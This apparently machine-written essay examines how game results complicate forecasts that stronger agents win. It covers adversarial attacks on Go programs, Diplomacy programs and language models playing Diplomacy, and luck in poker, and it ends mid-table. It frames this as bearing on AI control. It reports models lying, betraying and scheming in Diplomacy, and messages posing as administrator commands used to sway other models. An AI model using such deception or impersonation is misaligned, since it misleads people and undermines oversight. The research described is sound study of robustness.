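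*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends that people who assume structural advantages usually beat intelligence try playing Leela. Its author finds the games much less useful in the debate over AI control, the plan to confine and monitor AI systems while they do safety research. The author and the plan's supporters mostly agree on how plausible it is that an AI of roughly human ability would escape, and the author doubts the plan for other reasons.

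## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Unlike the handicap in an odds game, which everyone can see before the first move, a program's weakness can be unknown even to the people who built it. Researchers found such a weakness in the strongest publicly available Go program and used it to beat that program with an opponent that loses to amateurs.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

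KataGo is a Go program that David Wu published in 2019. It learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Its neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead, using these outputs to choose which continuations to examine. Without search, it plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human.

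Nobody expected KataGo to play perfectly, but there was some reason to hope that it would be hard to exploit. A strategy that secures the value of the game has nothing to fear from any opponent. Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy falls short of this:

exploitability = best average result any opponent can get against the strategy − value of the game

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. A program that plays millions of games against itself should also find its more obvious weaknesses and learn to avoid them. No one can calculate a Go program's exploitability, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but the win rate of any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound. If the two sides play Black equally often, the contest is symmetric, so two perfect players would each win 50 per cent of games on average.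 An opponent that wins 97 per cent of such games therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program to beat it. They call this program the adversary and KataGo the victim. The adversary follows an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. It could make only the moves open to any player, but during training the researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read its output. They did not use the network's numerical weights.

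KataGo stayed frozen while the adversary trained against it, whereas in self-play both sides improve together. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The researchers also changed how the adversary searches. A program trained by self-play looks ahead on the assumption that its opponent would choose the same moves it would, which would be badly wrong in this match. So whenever the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it ran KataGo's network and sampled a reply from the resulting move probabilities. Joshi's odds-playing version of Leela also allows for its opponent's mistakes, but it has to estimate them, whereas this adversary could query KataGo's network directly. The method is still approximate because it leaves out KataGo's search. The researchers tried a more exact version that simulated this search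 too, but it multiplied the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines.

The adversary began with a random network, which would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength and learned little about how to win. The KataGo project publishes old versions of its network, so the researchers first trained the adversary against an early version and moved to a later one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest network without search, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

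The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary took one corner and left a few scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. People would normally agree that those stones were as good as captured and ignore them. The scoring rules for computer Go count them, so KataGo got no points for that area. After KataGo passed, the adversary also passed and won on points.

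This looks like a technicality, although KataGo had trained under those same rules. The researchers removed it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. A new adversary, trained against the repaired KataGo, found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The second adversary uses the cyclic attack. It places a small group of stones in a region where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group, which is often good play, and the surrounding stones join up to form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside, leaving it with enemy stones on both sides and fewer and fewer empty points next to it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. The adversary fills the last empty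 point and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

KataGo forecasts its own chance of winning as it plays, and in these games the forecast is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues found that it typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

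The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing repair. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move throughout.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only fifty games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. More search clearly helps KataGo avoid this mistake, but searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and KataGo still loses most of its games to an opponent that searches less than a ten-thousandth as much. Letting the adversary search more than 600 positions per move did not help it, which suggests that it does not win by looking further ahead.

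Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, on a single graphics processor. That is 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo. The figure matters because a less interesting way to beat KataGo would be to train a better Go program for longer. The adversary is clearly not a better Go program, since even novices beat it when Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month.

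People can also copy the adversary's method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied its games and then played without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else was running on the same server. He won more than 90 per cent of the games. In the chess games above, the engine gave the odds, but Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would beat practically any opponent.

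### A loop in who beats whom

The results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Mathematicians call this structure non-transitive.

No single strength rating can represent this, because ratings put all players on one scale. By Elo's formula, a 97.3 per cent score against KataGo puts the adversary about 620 points above it. Suppose KataGo is 800 points above an amateur, which is surely an underestimate. The adversary should then be 1,420 points above the amateur and lose to them about once in 3,500 games, but the amateur usually wins.

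Collecting more results would not fix the ratings. Suppose the adversary almost always beats KataGo, KataGo almost always beats an amateur, and the amateur almost always beats the adversary. If they all play each other equally often, each wins about half its games, so all three get equal ratings. The formula then predicts an even contest for each pair, even though anyone who had watched the games could predict the winner.

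Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as the players get better. If so, loops should be common among beginners and rare at KataGo's level. That may still be true of players who are all trying to play well, but the adversary was trained only to beat KataGo.

This shows that the forecast is ambiguous. "The opposition is weaker than the agent" can mean that the opponent does worse than the agent against players in general, or that it usually loses to the agent. Among people who learned Go in the usual way, a player who is weaker in one sense is almost always weaker in the other, so ratings are a good guide to both. The adversary is much weaker than KataGo against players in general, but their game depends only on how they play against each other, where the adversary is much stronger.

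The assumption of reliable competence also fails. Suppose KataGo mishandles a type of position that arises in one ordinary game in 10,000. Its record would hardly show the flaw, and a forecaster who relied on that record would be right nearly every time. But an opponent who can create the position at will can beat KataGo repeatedly. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them.

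### Why self-play missed the rings

One explanation is that KataGo rarely encountered such positions in training. A KataGo developer gave this explanation in a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about later experiments on the same weakness. Fights between large groups of stones vary enormously, depending on how many empty points each group has, whether a group can make itself safe, and whether there is another fight inside it. Self-play explores the ordinary kinds reasonably well but rarely produces rings. The developer thinks that what the network learns about ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings, so many flaws remain, including in positions that people find simple. Each adversary probably finds one or two of these flaws more or less by accident, and its training then does not push it to find others.

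This also fits how KataGo trains through self-play. Both copies misjudge rings in the same way, so neither has a reason to build one around the other. Without losing games because of the mistake, KataGo can't learn to correct it.

The same flaw appears in other programs, which suggests that it comes from a shared method rather than something specific to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to novices and whose search modelled both opponents as KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand while it searched 100,000 positions per move. Others have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

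Wang and colleagues also describe independent work by Timbers and colleagues, who used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero. Their attacker won 90 per cent of games against the replica's network alone and 65 per cent when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

### Three attempts at a defence

A novice can avoid the ring once someone explains it, so it seems reasonable to expect that a superhuman program could learn to avoid it from examples. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching this. They wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders a person would avoid, and that no attacker could beat reliably after a small amount of training. They tested each defence against known attacks and then trained new ones against it.

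KataGo's developer introduced the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games (0.08 per cent at first, later a few tenths of a per cent) started from hand-made positions with a ring already forming. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games that Wang and colleagues ran against a May 2023 network searching only 32 positions per move. After they trained the adversary further against that network, it used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

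Tseng and colleagues attacked a December 2023 network that had received more than twice as much of this training. One of their new adversaries again used a ring. Another found an unrelated weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back immediately, but the rules of Go forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively captured survives.

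According to KataGo's developer, the rule against repetition almost never affects which move is best, and similar-looking exchanges of stones are usually harmless. When he changed the version of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it seems to have learned that the rule doesn't matter.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 network, this time with a larger, elongated ring.

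The second defence was an arms race. Starting from KataGo and the original adversary, the researchers trained KataGo until it resisted the current attack, then trained the adversary until it found a new one, and repeated this nine times. While KataGo was being trained, 18 per cent of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, as long as it searched at least a little. The last adversary could still beat it, and so could a new one trained from an early starting point without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo.

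The new adversary began by getting KataGo to form "bamboo joints", according to the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*. These are pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. They often connect stones efficiently in normal games, but in these games they became parts of the ring.

The third defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Each layer of a convolutional network works out what is happening at a point from the points around it, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. A transformer can relate any two points on the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals,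 but it was still vulnerable to rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move.

The table shows how the defended programs did against the new attacks. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024) and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions it searches per move | Attacker's wins |
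|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | same newly trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
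| Transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The newly trained attack in the arms race almost stopped working once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original adversary won 97 per cent of games against the undefended KataGo with the same amount of search. The attacks still took much less computation than training their victims. The gift attack took 6 per cent as much, the newly trained ring attack less than 5 per cent, and the last adversary in the series 26 per cent.

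The transformer result is somewhat less impressive than the others because its victim was weaker. The project's page on the *Vision transformer* rates that program just short of superhuman when it searches 32,768 positions per move. The result still shows that convolution alone does not explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may explore little.

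Each time someone repaired KataGo, the attackers found another way to win through further training, at least when KataGo's search was limited. After these experiments, one could forecast that this would happen again, but few people would have guessed that the next way to win would involve giving away two stones.

### Newer networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results with ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They took positions with a ring already on the board from 24 games between the original adversary and KataGo, and had their networks play on from each position 30 times. A purely convolutional network lost 70 per cent of the games, while ResTNet lost 24 per cent.

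The mixed network judges rings better, but this is weak evidence of a successful defence because Ju and colleagues tested it against the existing adversary and left the design of new attacks to future work. KataGo's first defence did even better on this test, reducing the original adversary's wins to zero, but further training of the adversary reversed much of that gain. The mixed network also learned from human games and was not shown to be superhuman.

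KataGo has since adopted transformers as well. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis based on KataGo, describes the new networks as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. It gives no results against rings or against an adversary trained on the new networks. Greater strength in ordinary play is little evidence that they would do well against either, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first adversary beat it. Whether the new networks can resist a new attack is still unknown.

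### A fixed target and unlimited practice

The attackers had two advantages that an opponent outside a laboratory might lack. KataGo did not change while they trained against it, and they could query it as often as they liked. Losing thousands of practice games used up computing time but did them no other harm.

The second advantage is less of a limitation than it seems. Pelrine had no access to the network of the program he beat on the server, and he didn't need thousands of games against it. An earlier search on a public copy had already found a strategy simple enough for a person to learn. An attacker could practise on an open program and then use what worked against a closed one with similar flaws. The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that an automatic attack is much less effective against a different program, but Pelrine could adapt the idea as he played.

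In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that access to an AI's strategy is decisive. He defines a superhuman general AI as one that outperforms people in some games, is never outperformed in any, and never plays worse than an average person. He proves that no such AI can exist if a rational human can read its strategy and the AI cannot predict the human's.

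The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing makes the total prize grow, but whoever stops gets the larger share. A player on the last turn should stop, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first turn. In experiments, though, people usually continue for a while and earn more. A machine that always stops at once therefore does worse than the average person. If it continues often enough to avoid this, a human who knows its strategy can stop at the most profitable moment and earn more than the machine.

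This argument does not carry over to Go. The centipede game is not zero-sum, since both players can gain by continuing. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy could reveal it without being at a disadvantage. Access to the strategy helps an opponent only if it has a flaw and the opponent can find it. Ismail assumes a human who always finds the best reply, but no one can do that in Go, where Wang and colleagues needed six processor-years to find a good one.

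KataGo's inability to learn during a match is a more serious limitation. The original adversary could win 1,000 out of 1,000 games against the network without search because KataGo did not change between games. A person who had lost a ring of stones once or twice would start to watch for the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving programs a similar defence that updates while an attacker is still looking for a weakness.

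In their arms race, KataGo quickly learned to beat each new adversary more than 95 per cent of the time when it searched 256 positions per move. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. If KataGo could learn as it played, an attacker who had to practise in public might therefore need a lot of computation to find each new attack and win only a few games with it. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a program that nobody can exploit, although nine rounds were not enough.

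An attacker with a private copy of the program would be in a better position, because it could prepare against the copy, keep the method secret, and first use it in a game that mattered. Learning would then protect the program only from the second game onwards, unless it had already learned to play differently since the copy was made. That would be enough protection in a match of a hundred games, but not in a single game.

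It is also unclear how far the Go results apply elsewhere. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust program, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves and the programs are so far ahead of people. Both could be right, because the defender has only a limited set of moves to guard against, but the attacker has an exact copy of the opponent and can make as many attempts as its resources allow, with no penalty for failing.

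## One strong player among seven in Diplomacy

Every contest discussed so far has had two sides. Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, has seven players, and a player better than each of the other six may still have to face several of them at once.

Each player runs one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, mostly major cities, and a player can keep one army or fleet for each centre they hold. Russia starts with four units and everyone else with three. The first player to hold 18 centres, a majority, wins. The surviving players can also agree to a draw, and about half of all games end that way.

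Players begin each turn by negotiating, usually in private. They can promise anything, because the rules don't enforce promises. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so one unit cannot drive another out of a province by itself. The attack needs support from a second unit, which can belong to another player. Players start with only three units each, so they usually need a neighbour's help to make progress.

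### Six against one

Calhamer drew on the card game Hearts, where he had noticed that players did better when they teamed up against the leader. The same thing happens in Diplomacy. Suppose one player has 12 centres and the other six hold the remaining 22. If those six keep fighting each other, the leader will probably reach the 18 needed to win, but if they combine, they outnumber the leader by almost two to one. They have good reason to combine, since they get nothing if the leader wins, although each would prefer the others to do the fighting.

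So the forecast's third assumption, that any opposition is weaker than the agent, can fail even when the agent is stronger than each rival, because the rivals together may be stronger than the agent. The assumption is more likely to fail when the agent is doing well, because its success gives the others a reason to unite.

If every game had a winner and all seven players were equally good, each would win one game in seven, or 14.3 per cent. A player who won twice that often would be very good, but would still lose 71 per cent of games.

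### Two equilibria in one small game

Predicting who will combine against whom can be impossible, even for a forecaster who knows all the players well, as a small example shows. Germany and Italy both border France and Austria. Suppose that each can attack one of those neighbours this turn, that an attack succeeds only if both choose the same target, and that success is worth one point to each. The first number in each cell is Germany's payoff and the second is Italy's.

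| | Italy attacks France | Italy attacks Austria |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks France** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Germany attacks Austria** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both attack France, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if both attack Austria. In a third equilibrium, each tosses a fair coin to choose, and they pick the same target half the time.

Suppose France's player is the best at the table. In the first equilibrium France loses ground, and in the second it faces a weakened rival. The forecaster can know everyone's goals and that they all reason perfectly, and still not know which will happen. She would also need to know what Germany and Italy expect of each other, which might depend on custom, an earlier game or a conversation she didn't hear.

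Two-player zero-sum games can also have several equilibria, but all of them give the same value, and a player can use a strategy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent has in mind. In the table above, however, a player who follows one equilibrium while the partner follows the other gets nothing.

### A program that learned without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, to play "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. They can still cooperate, but only by guessing each other's intentions from the moves on the board.

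A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so no program can compare them all. DORA uses one neural network to propose promising combinations for each player and another to estimate how well each player would stand afterwards. It treats the turn as a small game restricted to those proposals and computes an approximate equilibrium. It then tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the new combination to the proposals if it would do better against the other players' equilibrium strategies. Both networks train on the results. All of the training comes from self-play, with no human games.

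The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and the same target of 18 centres. They invited its top players and gave them unlimited practice against DORA. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent in 13 games as France, the harder side, which wins only about a third of games between equal programs. Its overall score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. Like the Go programs above, it still had weaknesses. An opponent trained to exploit it won between 86 and 90 per cent of games, depending on how much DORA searched.

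With seven players, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another and then swapped them round. A win scores 100 per cent. In a draw, a player with C centres gets

score = C² / (sum of the squares of all players' centres)

so a player with ten centres gets 100/196, or 51 per cent, if the other six have four each. Equally good players would average 14.3 per cent.

DORA's opponents included DipNet, which learned from human games, and SearchBot, which adds search to networks trained on human games. The researchers also built a program, called "human-started" here, that started from human games and then improved by self-play.

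| Program A | Program B | A alone among six Bs | B alone among six As |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | human-started | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

No single scale of strength fits these results, because each program scores below average when it plays alone against six copies of the other. DORA scores a little below average among six SearchBots, which suggests that SearchBot is slightly better. A lone SearchBot should then score above the average of 14.3 per cent among six DORAs, but it scores 1.1 per cent.

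The last row is the most convincing. The two DORAs learned by the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training, so there is little reason to think either is much stronger. Yet each does far worse than average when playing against six copies of the other.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues attribute this to multiple equilibria. An order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack. Two allies therefore need to agree on who attacks, who supports and where, and any consistent set of habits may be stable once everyone follows it. Six copies of one program share the same habits, while the outsider has learned different ones, so its skill in playing by its own habits doesn't help it coordinate with them.

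The researchers call these results the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy, but the evidence is indirect. With more than two players, their method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. The scores also show only that these particular outsiders do badly among six DORAs. Confirming an equilibrium would require showing that no lone player could do better than a seventh DORA, and nobody tried to train a player that could.

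The program whose training started from human play did much better among programs trained on human play, which suggests that where training starts affects which habits a program learns. The researchers conclude that self-play alone may not be enough to produce a superhuman player of seven-player Diplomacy.

### Cicero

In 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced Cicero, a program that plays the full game with negotiation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how Cicero combined a language model with a planner. Self-play from scratch had already produced superhuman players of multiplayer poker, and the researchers suggest this was possible because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

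Cicero needed to know human habits, so its designers used records of 125,261 online games. To predict what player i would do, the planner assumed that the player was maximising

U = u(π, others) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, u is its expected result given what the others do, and τ is how people usually play in that position after those messages. D measures how far π departs from τ. When λ is large, the planner predicts that the player will behave like a typical human, and when λ is small, it predicts that the player will choose whatever works best. In the small game above, Italy could learn which target to expect from a record of what people usually do in Germany's position. After predicting the other players' moves, Cicero chose a good reply and wrote messages consistent with its plans.

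Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told they were facing a program in those games. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

That is a very good record, but about three-quarters of the points went to other players. Before a typical game, a forecaster should have expected Cicero to do better than any particular opponent, but should not have expected it to win.

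### Language models as players

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training. The media company Every ran games among 18 of them for *AI Diplomacy* (2025) and reported that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. OpenAI's o3 schemed against the others, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over winning. Anyone who forecast Claude's results by assuming it was trying to win would have been wrong about its goal, regardless of how well it could play.

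Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested models more systematically. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Players scored one point for each extra year they survived and each centre they held at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. Larger models did better on average, and average scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking. General ability was therefore a useful guide, but results varied so much between games that the models' confidence intervals often overlapped even after 20 games.

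The experiment also gives some evidence of hostility towards leaders. After each round of negotiation, every model rated its relationship with each of the others, from −2 for an enemy to +2 for an ally. The ratings a player received usually fell as its army grew. o3 was unusual in staying on good terms with the others as its army grew large.

This friendliness may have held o3 back. Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages for o3 and Kimi-K2, another strong model. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. If so, negotiation made a real capability gap harder to see, although this compares only two models.

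A strong negotiator might instead break up a coalition. In another experiment, all six other powers initially regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Messages disguised as an administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary methods, but improved the targets' ratings of Turkey by more than twice as much. The same small model, Mistral-Small, played all six targets, so other models might be harder to fool. The experiment also measured only how the targets rated Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it.

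Sometimes the others hardly resist a leader. When the researchers rewrote Devstral-Small's instructions to demand constant attack, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. A strong player wins only a minority of games if the others combine against it or are good enough to compete separately. *DipLLM* (2025) reports a more typical result for a language model trained specifically to play Diplomacy without messages. The model was tested against several baseline programs, facing six copies of the same program in each game. It won 22.3 per cent of games and lost all its centres in 27.4 per cent.

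### Secret alliances with fixed teams

Lying and secret cooperation do not by themselves make the stronger side hard to predict. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), language models played Blood on the Clocktower, in which a good team tries to identify and execute a Demon before the evil team kills them all. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 4.6 by 430 Elo points after 386 games. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to an expected score of about 92 per cent.

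Much of the difference from Diplomacy probably comes from the teams. Clocktower assigns every player to one of two teams, so the contest is again between two sides, and the weaker players cannot all unite against the strongest one.

Even with fixed teams, it can be hard to tell which partners work best together. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked all 28 possible pairs of eight language models in Werewolf, a similar game of hidden teams. One pair beat another if both its members won and both members of the other pair lost. One ranking method could only sort the pairs into six groups. The paper suggests that missing data may be part of the reason, since 368 of the 756 entries in its comparison table were empty. But 336 of those entries were for pairs that share a model, which can never be compared under that definition. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons were missing, so the coarse ranking may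 have more to do with the small number of games per comparison, or with pairs that really are hard to rank.

### Averages and safe moves

Averages over many games are much easier to predict than single games. If one player has a one in four chance of winning each game and another, playing at a separate table, has a one in seven chance, the better player will have more wins after 40 games each with a probability of about 86 per cent. After 200 games each, the probability is more than 99 per cent.

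Such a forecast holds only for similar opponents. DORA averaged 22.8 per cent among copies of DipNet and 2.2 per cent among copies of the human-started program, and playing more games would not have closed that gap. A forecaster who has seen a program succeed in one group should check whether the next group plays the same way.

Some moves are also predictable because they help under almost any alliance. Twelve supply centres belong to nobody at the start, and players usually capture them within the first few turns. An extra centre supports an extra unit, which is useful whoever the enemy is. A competent player also rarely leaves a home centre open to capture, because players can build new units only in their home centres.

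The effect of other moves depends on how the neighbours interpret them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert recalls a match in which Diplodocus, a later Meta program for the version of the game without messages, entered one of Austria's home centres early. Experienced players often treat that as an act of war.

The same work quotes an experienced player on a habit that brought one of these programs very good results. The player suspects that people could raise their averages by copying the habit, but hates the idea of throwing away a game that might otherwise have gone very well.

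## Why the stronger poker player often loses

Chance affects every hand of poker, whereas chess, Go and Diplomacy use no cards or dice. The forecast's fourth assumption, that the agent's actions rather than chance decide the result, is therefore false in poker.

Researchers mostly study no-limit Texas hold'em, often the two-player "heads-up" form. Each player receives two private cards. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot, and players usually count their winnings in big blinds. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each deal. Players can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins.

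A player can play correctly and still lose. Suppose two players have each put in 10 big blinds and, with one card to come, one of them has a 70 per cent chance of winning. On average she gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 big blinds, but she loses 10 three times in ten.

### Bluffing at random

Opponents will fold to a player who bets only with strong cards and call one who bluffs all the time. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus, point out that the value of an action in poker depends on how often the player takes it.

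Suppose all the cards have been dealt, the pot holds 100 chips, and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. She can bet 100. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200. If a third of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him ⅓ × 200 − ⅔ × 100 = 0 on average, the same as folding. If she bluffs more often, he profits by always calling, and if she bluffs less often, he does better by always folding. So she should bet every unbeatable hand and bluff at random, averaging one bluff for every two unbeatable hands. He should also call at random, half the time, so that her bluffs win 100 as often as they lose 100.

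Even an equally good opponent who knows a poker player's exact strategy may not know whether her next bet is a bluff. In Vinge's Principle, the weaker player cannot predict the move because he cannot work out which move is best. In poker, the opponent can work out the best strategy, but that strategy only assigns a probability to each move. Even the designers of a program that plays this way cannot predict its next bluff.

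Libratus raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8 per cent in the later part of a hand, so that its opponents had to keep adapting. Brown and Sandholm found that removing rare actions from its prepared strategy seemed to help against an older program that did not adapt. In the final version they kept those actions in the later betting rounds, because removing them makes play more predictable and so easier to exploit.

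### How long skill takes to show

Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Suppose a player has that edge, and that her result over 100 hands has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. After n blocks of 100 hands, her expected winnings are n times as large, but the standard deviation is only √n times as large because good and bad luck partly cancel. If her total winnings follow a normal distribution,

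P(ahead) = Φ(edge × √n / standard deviation)

where Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the probability of a result less than that many standard deviations above the mean.

| Hands | n | Expected winnings | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 94% |

After 100 hands, the stronger player is hardly more likely to be ahead than behind. After 10,000, she still has almost a one in three chance of being behind. At about 40 seconds a hand, a typical pace for professionals, 100,000 hands take roughly 1,100 hours. A player with half her edge needs four times as many hands to have the same chance of being ahead.

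The formula assumes hands are independent and the edge stays constant. It is only approximate for short sessions, where one or two large pots can decide the result.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Luck takes so long to average out in poker that early matches between programs and professionals lasted for days and could still be inconclusive. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

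Libratus, its successor, played four heads-up specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, over 20 days in January 2017. Spice (2017) reported in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* that betting sites put the odds against Libratus at between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1. The organisers scheduled 120,000 hands and reduced the luck of the deal by pairing the professionals and giving one player in each pair the cards that Libratus held against the other. If Libratus had the better cards against Les, for example, Les's partner had them against Libratus.

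Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each professional individually. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which means a result this extreme would be very unlikely if the two sides were equally good. Their calculation assumes the hands were independent, which is only approximately true because both sides adapted during the match. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus used the professionals' play to find three weaknesses in its strategy each night and repair them.

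The p-value implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, and so a standard deviation of about 140 big blinds for a block of 100 hands. By the formula above, a program with Libratus's edge would be ahead after 100 hands only about 54 per cent of the time.

Pluribus, a later program by the same researchers, played the six-player game. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm report two experiments from 2019. In the first, Pluribus played against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not deliberately team up against them.

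| Match | Hands | Program's margin per 100 hands | Standard error | Method for reducing luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
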